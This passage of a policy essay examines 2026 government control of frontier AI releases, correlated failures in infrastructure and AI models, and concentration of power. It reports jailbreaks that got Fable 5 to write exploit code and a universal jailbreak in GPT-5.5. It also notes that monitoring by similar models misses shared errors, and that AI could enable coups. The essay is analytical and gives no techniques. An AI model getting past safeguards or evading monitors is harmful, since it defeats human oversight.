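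Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) instead calls on the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status American law reserves for systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The government could then choose a lead agency, decide which companies belong to the sector, and set up ways to share warnings about threats. CyberScoop reports that the nonprofit wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to be the lead agency. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes designating only AI data centers, as the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector.

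One of CISA's criteria for a new sector is whether losing it would be debilitating. Much of the evidence from Americans for Responsible Innovation is about how widely people use AI. In a 2024 survey, for example, 64 percent of federal employees used it daily or several times a week. But frequent use doesn't show that losing AI would be debilitating, since an employee who loses a writing assistant for a day can still write. The group's examples of fraud detection at banks and targeting in military operations are better evidence of dependence.

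| | What it would centralize | Who would be in charge | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sitaraman** | Duties to customers, some limits on ownership | Legislatures and regulators | Only if it included licensing |
| **Amodei** | Rule-making, with a limited state veto | Government, using outside testers | Yes, for four risks |
| **Hassabis** | Rule-making | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Yes, once the tests became mandatory |
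| **Americans for Responsible Innovation** | Security rules and threat information | A lead federal agency | Not through the designation itself |

### A voluntary review

The Trump administration came to office opposed to this sort of oversight. On its first day it canceled a Biden-era requirement that AI companies give the government their safety test results. Claude Mythos Preview changed some officials' minds. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave it to a small group of organizations to help them secure their software, and said it had found thousands of serious flaws.

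Tech Policy Press describes two factions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross saw a national security emergency. The venture capitalist David Sacks and his allies wanted to protect a competitive industry from the government. Officials rewrote a draft executive order to rule out compulsory licensing, but Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory. The White House shelved the draft in May. Semafor reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had persuaded it to do so, and that OpenAI had supported the order.

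Trump signed a version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together.

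All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", modeled on the agency that approves drugs, but Tech Policy Press notes that both the May draft and the final text forbid one. The order is narrower than Amodei's plan because its tests cover only hacking. Because the tests are secret, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

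### Fable 5 goes offline

Ten days later, the government used a compulsory power instead. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. On June 12, Anthropic received a government letter directing it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a U.S. official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

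The directive was an export control, a restriction on supplying technology to foreigners. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not mention American customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone worldwide, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that evening.

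The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also makes its own models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

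Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the code for the one exploit. If those results are right, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used Kimi instead. But the results come from the company with the most to gain from playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

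Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI program that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. On June 26 the government let a set of U.S. organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests, according to Fortune (2026).

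California barred Waymo from its freeways under published rules and told the company what to fix, whereas Anthropic had to work out from conversations with officials what the government had found. Anthropic said it still believed the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to everyone, because no company can yet prevent every jailbreak.

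The suspension also led to some private rule-making. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

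### A list of approved customers

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

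OpenAI complied on June 26. It shared the names of proposed customers with the government and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said such a process should not become the long-term default. In OpenAI's own tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the strongest version of the model had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the general release would follow on July 9, about two weeks after the limited one.

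For those two weeks OpenAI supplied only customers the government had cleared, the opposite of what a duty to serve requires. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan objected that there were no published criteria and no way to appeal, so officials could favor some companies over others. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school's AI lab, called the broader pattern a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, similarly complained about licensing without consistent rules.

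### The regulator that stalled

Industry leaders complained about these improvised decisions, and the administration began to consider a permanent body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported in July that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Wiles was reviewing the plan. Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization covering the most advanced developers. By late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work on the order had stalled.

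In mid-September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, treats the remark as a warning. The Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* let the president dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve, so an AI regulator would answer to the White House. Gadinis raises the same objection to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune's plan for an office that could block releases, and the Treasury's plan for a body that he says would report to a Treasury official.

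Thomas accepts that the supervising agency would be under political control but thinks the president could not remove the members of a private, nonprofit board. That protection is only partial, because the supervisor would still approve every rule and could veto new board members. A president who controlled the supervisor could therefore obstruct the board without firing anyone.

Gadinis would rather copy how accounting sets its standards. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973, and for decades it was effectively a club. It became independent in 2001, after the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. Board members now work full-time and have given up their ties to accounting firms, and more than 140 jurisdictions require the standards. Gadinis wants a similar board for AI, with auditors to check that companies follow its rules. The committee's history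 also shows how much private standards depend on governments, since the committee reformed under pressure from the SEC and national laws make companies use its standards.

### State laws

The states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. Under New York's RAISE Act, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and could pay up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a payments-industry news site. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

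Amodei, whose company supported all three, calls them transparency laws. They help the public judge a company's precautions, but the company still decides what level of safety is enough. Even the audits will be hard to interpret without an agreed standard. When California began registering AI auditors in September, Gadinis asked what standard they would inspect against.

Three sets of reporting rules are a modest burden for a company the size of OpenAI, but a dozen conflicting sets could be a serious problem. The law firm Pillsbury reports that members of both parties in Congress have drafted a federal framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws. This would centralize rule-making in Washington, but it would also reduce overall control if the federal rules were weaker than the state laws they replaced.

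### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union put its rules in a statute first. Its AI Act sets duties for the makers of all general-purpose models, with extra duties for the makers of the most powerful ones, and the European Commission enforces them. The Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2, 2026. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a website on corporate compliance, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act also lets the Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. On paper, European control is therefore more centralized than American control, though a company can read the rules in advance and challenge a fine in court.

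In China the national government controls entry to the market. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Officials can therefore block new services, but they have approved many companies, which compete fiercely.

In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne, a Singapore news site, reports that the draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad but would not stop foreigners from using them through websites and apps. The American order in June did the reverse by cutting off users of a model that stayed on the company's own computers.

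### Who gains from the rules?

When Amodei called for a government veto, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its lead or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, since Vail welcomed telephone regulation in return for relief from competition.

Neither Amodei nor Hassabis asks for that relief. Their rules would apply to any company whose models crossed the threshold, and Hassabis would exempt everyone below it. But the details could still favor established companies. Thomas concedes that these companies would want to set the threshold to suit themselves, so he would have the supervisor set it. In his design, companies offering open-weight models would have to obey the supervisor's rules but would have no part in the self-regulatory body. Hassabis, by contrast,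 would give open-source developers seats on the board. Open-weight models are often the cheapest competition, so this difference could affect prices as well as safety.

Pre-release review can also hurt the leading companies. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one in December 2026. A 30-day review would cut that lead to 63 days if it delayed only the leader, but wouldn't change it if every company faced the same delay. A leading company therefore has a commercial reason to want reviews that also cover its rivals, including foreign ones, as Hassabis proposes. It would also lose less time if the government tested the model while the company was still finishing its own tests.

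The large companies don't agree, either. OpenAI supported the May draft, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who also control AI developers, helped stop it. Semafor's account is about that draft, which called for voluntary reviews, so it doesn't show what Zuckerberg thought of the regulator proposed in July. A company trying to catch up has its own commercial reason to resist oversight, and both men may also have believed oversight would do more harm than good.

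Some of the security evidence comes from outside the companies that might profit from it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding those flaws. So the danger that prompted the new controls was real, even if Anthropic's publicity made it sound somewhat larger.

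Anthropic's conduct in June is hard to explain as a simple attempt to win protection. It lost the use of its newest product for more than two weeks and publicly disputed the order. A clear statute would suit it much better, as it would any company that already employs plenty of testers and lawyers. A rule can be justified on safety grounds and also serve its proponents' commercial interests, so it makes more sense to judge a proposal by its threshold, its costs and its treatment of open-weight models than by its proponents' motives.

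### Which kinds of control have arrived?

Frontier models are still privately owned by several companies, each of which runs its own. The nearest thing to a system operator is the clearinghouse that the June order directed the Treasury to set up with industry. It is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, so that organizations don't duplicate each other's work, and to decide which repairs come first. This covers the software that AI might attack, but not how the companies run their models.

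Frontier developers have almost no utility-style duties to customers. No American law requires them to serve everyone who asks or charge a fair price, and the government's main intervention in this area was to help choose who could buy. Rule-making has become somewhat more centralized, but it is split among three state governments, a voluntary federal program and the companies' own working groups.

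Direct government orders have gone further than any other form of utility-style control. Utilities have usually been regulated after a company gained a monopoly, but here the government gave orders in a market with several competitors, before it had settled on any general rules. It acted because of what hackers might do with a single model, not because a fault had spread from one connected system to another, so the events of June do little to support the claim that tight coupling leads to central control.

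The government also has less power to command AI companies than the Fable case suggests. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses their research had uncovered. In a joint statement on December 5, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

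## Does central control remove single points of failure or create them?

Central control can create a single point of failure, because everyone depends on the center. It can also remove one, because a central operator can buy spare equipment and switch to it when something breaks. The spare equipment helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the equipment it replaces.

### Why backups fail together

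Suppose a control room has two computers, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, both will fail on about one day in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). But they may share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a programming mistake, and then one fault can stop both. Let *p* be the chance that one computer fails, and *b* the share of its failures that have a common cause. The chance that both fail is then about

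*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

The term *bp* covers common causes, and the rest covers separate failures that happen on the same day. If one failure in ten has a common cause, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108, which is roughly eleven times the figure for independent computers.

| Number of computers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if one failure in ten has a common cause |
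|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

A third computer of the same kind cuts the risk by only 7 percent, because a common cause would stop it too. Making the two computers less alike would cut the risk by 45 percent if it lowered *b*, the share of failures with a common cause, to one in twenty. But operators rarely know *b* for a new program until something has gone wrong.

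### AT&T, 1990

At about 2:30 p.m. on January 15, 1990, one of AT&T's long-distance switches in New York developed a minor hardware fault. The switch stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it reset itself, and it notified the switches connected to it. This was routine, and callers would not normally have noticed. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reproduces the company's official account.

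When the New York switch began sending calls again, the other switches had to mark it as back in service. Their software had a flaw that left them vulnerable for several seconds while they did this. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged some data, and the processor handling them shut down to reset. Each switch had a backup processor, which took over, but then another closely spaced pair of calls arrived and it shut down too.

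The trouble then spread. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) relays AT&T director Larry Seese's explanation that when an affected switch recovered and started sending calls again, it affected its neighbors the same way the New York switch had affected it. In mid-December, AT&T had loaded the same new program into all 114 of its long-distance switches to help them reach a backup signaling network more quickly.

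About half of long-distance calls failed for much of the afternoon and night, according to Sims (1990) in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*. Engineers steadied the network by suspending traffic on the backup signaling links, and cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m. The next day they went back to the old program. AT&T had designed the network so that no single switch could bring it down, as Burke (1995) notes in *All Circuits are Busy Now*. That design did not protect callers against the same mistake in every switch.

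Networks run by separate companies can also share a point of failure. In 1991, customers lost phone service in Southern California, San Francisco and Pennsylvania, where different companies ran the local networks. Time reported that DSC Communications, which made equipment for those networks, blamed flaws in its own software.

GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), which covers 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991, suggests that software faults spread further than most. Hardware problems were more common, but the average software failure affected about 187,000 customers, compared with 29,000 for hardware. Much of the difference comes from one huge outage. Without it, the software average is still about 78,000.

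The FCC had done little about reliability before 1990. AT&T had four major disruptions between January 1990 and November 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), and other companies had disruptions too. In April 1992, the FCC began requiring companies to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and might have affected more than 50,000 customers, a threshold it later lowered to 30,000. It also set up an advisory council of industry leaders, users and state regulators, but neither step put the network back under one company.

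### Britain's airspace, 2023

Britain's flight-planning system failed on August 28, 2023, because two places had the same three-letter code. NATS uses a program to work out which part of each flight's route lies in British airspace. At 8:32 a.m. the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened next.

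The program found where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. It accepted a third, Deauville in France, because the plan contained its code, DVL. But in that plan DVL stood for Devil's Lake, North Dakota, so the aircraft appeared to leave British airspace before entering it.

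The program treated the data as corrupt and shut itself down to keep it from reaching controllers. The backup had its own power supply and stood in a separate room, but it ran the same software on the same hardware. It received the same flight plan and shut down as well, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the 700 to 800 usual in a busy period. Controllers still had four hours of stored data, but it became less accurate as flights changed, so NATS limited traffic. Each time engineers reconnected the program, the system that fed it sent the same flight plan again. NATS did not contact the manufacturer for more than four hours, and the manufacturer then found a solution within about half an hour. According to NATS, the program was fully working by 2:32 p.m., and the last restrictions ended at 6:03 p.m.

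Airlines canceled more than 1,500 flights, according to iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage*. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people, and its review panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. The automatic shutdown protected passengers in the air but disrupted travel for those waiting to leave. NATS recorded no safety incidents as a direct result of the failure.

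NATS quickly added filters to catch similar flight plans and corrected the program in September. The final report made 34 recommendations, according to Computer Weekly. One was that NATS explain which of its systems have backups that run different software. NATS has such backups for its most safety-critical systems, including radar and radio, but said the cost of developing and checking the different software was a major obstacle for other systems.

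NATS also estimated that about 200 extra staff could provide 80 percent of the program's capacity by hand in the busiest seven months, for £10.75 million a year. Over the five years the program had been in use, they would have cost about £54 million, less than this one failure. But airlines and passengers bore most of the failure's cost, while NATS would have paid for the extra staff. The comparison also leaves out the mistakes people make when typing. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost would justify hiring so many people.

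### Amazon's cloud, 2025

Backup copies of a program helped cause the failure at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automatic system that maintains access to DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use. Other computers find the database through DNS, the internet's address book. One program regularly draws up a new list of the database's addresses. Three copies of a second program, in separate groups of data centers, install the list, so updates can continue if one copy fails.

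Late on October 19, one copy was running unusually slowly and still had an old list. A second copy installed a much newer list and began deleting outdated ones. Meanwhile, the slow copy installed its old list over the new one. It had checked earlier that its list was the latest, but that check was now out of date. The second copy then deleted the old list, which was now the one in use, and left the database without an address. None of the three copies could repair the entry, so engineers had to do it.

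Customers could reach the database again in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. While the database was down, the system that manages Amazon's servers lost its connections to many of them. It then tried to restore them all, but there were so many that attempts expired before they finished, and the system kept adding new ones to the queue. Engineers, who had no established procedure for this, limited incoming work and restarted some machines. A later backlog made an automatic health check unreliable, and it removed working equipment from service until engineers turned off part of the check.

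The fault was in one region, Northern Virginia, but its effects spread much further. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. For a time, some customers of an Amazon data-analysis service could not log in with their usual credentials anywhere in the world, because the service relied on a system in Virginia. Customers who had copies of their database in other regions could still use them, though the copies were not fully up to date.

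Amazon turned off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the problem. It also promised new tests of server recovery and a limit on how much equipment a health check could remove. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the same region had failed for hours four years earlier, also starting with DNS errors.

Thousands of separate and mostly sensible choices in a competitive market, rather than any central order, made Amazon's Northern Virginia region a single point of failure. Amazon has only about 30 percent of the global cloud market, according to Layton, a telecommunications researcher. Stratechery's *Resiliency and Scale* attributes companies' dependence on the region to size and inertia. The region was Amazon's oldest and largest, had the cheapest computing, got new features first, and was the default in programming tutorials.

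### When everyone picks the same model

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied a similar problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Suppose two companies are each hiring one person from the same applicants, and a program ranks applicants more accurately than either company's staff. If both use the program, anyone it wrongly ranks low has no chance at either company. If the companies judge separately, one may spot a good applicant the other missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the companies can make worse hires overall with the shared program, even though each has good reason to use it.

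Their result holds even when the program doesn't break down. The same loss of variety could be more dangerous in safety-critical work, where second opinions are often meant to catch mistakes. If two hospitals use the same model to read X-rays, a patient who goes to the second for another opinion may get the same error.

Buying models from different companies protects against shared failures less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each question had four choices, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Some of the agreement probably came from tempting wrong answers that would also mislead people. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger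 and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Later that year, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reported that different models often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. This is weaker evidence about safety, because similar answers can all be good. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the exact figures may have changed.

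Suppose a grid operator uses a second model to check the first and calls a person whenever they disagree. Each model is wrong in 5 percent of cases. If their mistakes were independent, and they gave the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both were wrong, about one case in 1,200 would get past the check. Now suppose that the second model is wrong in 40 percent of the cases where the first is wrong, and that they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of the cases where both are wrong. About one case in 83 would get through, or fourteen times as many. The 40 percent is invented, but the example shows that a check by a similar model can be much weaker than it looks.

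The operator may also not know when to switch to a backup. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes a bank's credit-scoring model that becomes less accurate as the bank attracts a new type of customer. The model answers every request on time, so outage monitoring shows nothing wrong. The backup program in Britain took over within seconds because the main one had visibly stopped, but a model that keeps running and gives bad answers would not trigger that kind of switch.

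Having several suppliers still protects against some failures. A company that can switch to another developer's model can keep working when its usual supplier is offline, provided the two don't use the same failed data center. Outages can also have legal causes. A customer that used the two Anthropic models suspended in June 2026 as its main and backup would have lost both to one government order.

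### What a central operator can do

*Beyond infrastructure* (Howell, 2025) gives an economic reason for central coordination. If a region has two broadband companies and only one fails, the other can carry the most important traffic for both, perhaps by slowing down video. Society therefore has a strong interest in keeping them from failing together, but neither company has much reason to pay for that. A company might even prefer a joint outage to one of its own, because its reputation would not suffer alone. Competition can push each company to be reliable without making their failures independent.

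Competing companies may also be reluctant to promise to help each other. In October 1992, a flood at a Sprint switching station cut off service to 1.6 million people in the American Southeast. Rival long-distance companies offered to help but, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), objected to any formal mutual-aid agreement. Some carriers thought such agreements did not belong in a competitive market. A single operator would not have needed one. The 2003 blackout later showed how much time neighboring operators can lose when nobody knows who may give orders.

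Central coordination is especially useful when services have to restart. In *Into the next generation of digital protection*, Eli Noam describes a 2023 failure at Cloudflare, a company that helps websites run quickly and securely. Too many services came back at once and overwhelmed others that had been working. Amazon's engineers could slow requests and bring systems back in stages because they controlled the whole system. Separate companies would have had to agree on whose customers should wait.

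A single organization can still have no one in charge. The review of Britain's 2023 failure found that NATS made decisions jointly and that no one person was responsible for managing the incident. NATS itself concluded that giving one person an overview could have brought in the right experts sooner. But Howell argues that the more a government directs the response to a disaster, the less freedom companies have to improvise. Perrow has a similar worry about complex systems, where the people on the spot may understand the problem best.

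Central systems can also fail less often and still cause worse disasters. Suppose ten regional systems each serve 1 million people, and each fails for one day per decade on average. Together they cause 10 million person-days of disruption per decade, mostly in one region at a time. A single system that served all 10 million people and failed half as often would cause only 5 million, but each failure would affect everyone at once. For an email service, the lower average disruption might justify that risk. For ambulance dispatch, ten smaller failures could be much safer than one large one, because nearby regions could send help.

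A central operator could avoid part of this trade-off, for example by using different software in different regions or testing an update in one place before installing it everywhere. Central operation doesn't require identical equipment, although buying one product for the whole network is usually cheaper. If AT&T had first installed its new program on only a few switches, the flaw might have affected far fewer calls.

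### Supervising suppliers without a monopoly

Financial regulators in Europe have tried to manage companies' shared dependence on technology suppliers without choosing a single supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to test their systems, report incidents and manage the risks of relying on outside technology. It also puts the most critical suppliers under direct European oversight. In Britain, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators published joint rules for these suppliers in November 2024.

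British financial companies also have to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service, and show that they could stay within it in a severe but plausible crisis. Suppose a bank uses AI to check payments for fraud and decides that payments must never stop for more than two hours. If its AI supplier failed, the bank would need a way to resume payments within that time, perhaps with older software or more staff.

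These laws centralize rule-making and supervision, but not ownership or operation. Suppliers still compete, so when one fails, customers have more alternatives than they would under a regulated monopoly, though the alternatives may not fail independently.

Both sets of rules already cover AI as a tool that financial companies use. Direct supervision of AI developers has made less progress. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models. Shelby reported in July 2026 that observers expected Britain to designate major AI and cloud companies.

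Shelby argues that regulators also need to change what they measure. A limit on how long a service can be down does not cover a model that is available but wrong. He wants companies to list the AI models they depend on, work out how easily they could replace each one, and agree in advance on how bad a model's answers must be for it to count as having failed.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why rules for the customer alone are not enough. A developer may know a model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank may never hear about those weaknesses, especially if another company has adapted the model in between. Reed and colleagues want regulation to cover suppliers too, while leaving the bank with the main responsibility. Microsoft, which sells both cloud computing and AI, helped fund their research.

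Layton points out that American telephone companies have to maintain backup power and report outages, while cloud companies do not. She wants large cloud companies to pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telephone and internet service, so that it can pay for more cables and local data centers. More cables would not have fixed Amazon's faulty address list, though local data centers might have kept some services going. Layton works for a consulting firm that specializes in mobile telecommunications, an industry that could benefit if cloud companies shared the fund's costs.

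### Noam's case for public responsibility

Noam, an economist at Columbia University, thinks AI resilience should be a public responsibility. He argues that telephone and data networks became more reliable when several networks replaced the old monopoly, because traffic could take another route. But AI increasingly controls those networks, along with energy, transport and finance. He expects further AI systems to coordinate the ones that run each industry. If those coordinating systems broke down, having several cables or power lines might not help.

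He thinks companies will spend too little on preventing this because they do not pay for most of the damage their failures cause, a problem like the one in Kunreuther and Heal's airline model. He doubts that private insurance can make up for this, since nobody can estimate the chance or cost of a very rare AI failure.

Noam's most practical proposals are minimum standards for critical systems. Essential AI providers and their main suppliers would need recovery plans, redundant equipment, and regular stress tests. The AI that manages a network would have to run separately from the data centers it manages. Different companies' systems would need common ways to communicate so that they could help each other in a crisis. The government could provide backup networks and data centers, and insurance of last resort. He opposes licensing AI software before release because he thinks the reviews would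 be too slow for products that change so quickly.

The standards would need to specify what counts as redundancy. A government data center that ran the same model as the private one would have the same weakness as Britain's flight-planning backup. A different model, and people who could work without any model, would cost more but protect against more kinds of failure.

Noam also expects AI will have to monitor other AI, since people cannot react fast enough to every attack or fault. He says any technology for handing control back to people must be completely independent of the systems it controls. The research on correlated errors suggests such independence will be hard to get from two large language models, even from different companies. A simple program with fixed limits, like the interlocking on a railway, might be a better safeguard.

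He doesn't settle how many AI companies would be best. Having only a few makes it easier for a regulator to inspect them all, but gives customers fewer ways to spread their risk. He also leaves open whether countries will eventually need "a national or even global control room" for emergencies. A control room that could only disconnect a failing system would be safer than one that ran every system all the time, because the systems could keep working if the control room broke down.

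## Who would hold power if AI were centrally controlled?

An organization that directed what AI systems do would have much broader power than a control room that could only disconnect failing ones. A grid operator can black out a city and a monopoly can overcharge it, but neither can use electricity to draft laws, read citizens' messages or guard a ruler. Directing a general-purpose AI system is more like having a large, obedient staff than running a power grid, because the system can already do some of the work of officials and analysts, and with robots it might one day do the work of soldiers.

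Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that comparing AI with infrastructure hides a difference between them. In their view, electricity and the printing press mainly strengthened people and institutions that already had power, whereas some AI systems have become centers of power themselves. Such systems screen job applicants, decide loans and coordinate supplies with little human involvement. The article treats them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, and proposes checks and balances among all four. The claim is about how the systems function, not about whether they are persons. But calling a lending program an actor can draw attention away from the bank that chose it and the company that trained it, which are the parties a court can hold responsible.

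*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that one group can be in control while another has lost it. An electricity customer sets her own goals, and the utility affects only whether she has the electricity to pursue them. An AI developer has more power over the people who rely on its model, because training also affects which tasks the model will do and what advice it gives.

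### One project or several?

The most centralized arrangement under discussion is a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought compared one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

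A single project would end the race among Western companies. Pooling their computers might also extend its lead over China, and it could use some of that lead to work more carefully. But the Chinese government might see the merger as a threat and speed up its own work. Hadshar and Davidson therefore thought the overall effect on racing was unclear.

They were also unsure whether centralization would improve security. A single project would give spies fewer places to attack, and the government would have a strong reason to protect it. But a famous national project would attract more determined spies, and the government could help several companies protect their models without merging the companies.

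The clearest difference between a single AI project and several was the risk of concentrated power. Several developers can expose each other's abuses, and customers who distrust one can go to another. A single project would have no outside competitor, and its leaders would probably work closely with the government that was supposed to supervise them. Mainly for this reason, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively leaned against centralization. They thought how well projects were run mattered more than how many there were, so an accountable single project could be better than several reckless companies.

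A single project could also be easier to hold accountable. Legislators would know whom to question after an accident. Noam points out that a regulator can inspect a few companies more easily than many, and inspecting one project would be easier still. But that advantage disappears if the inspectors answer to the same officials who run the project. The FAA, for example, both runs American air traffic control and regulates its safety. With AGI, the inspectors might also depend on the project's own models to do their work.

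### How AI could help someone seize power

A would-be dictator has always needed other people's help. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants may leak a plan or work slowly. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for their help by doing their jobs.

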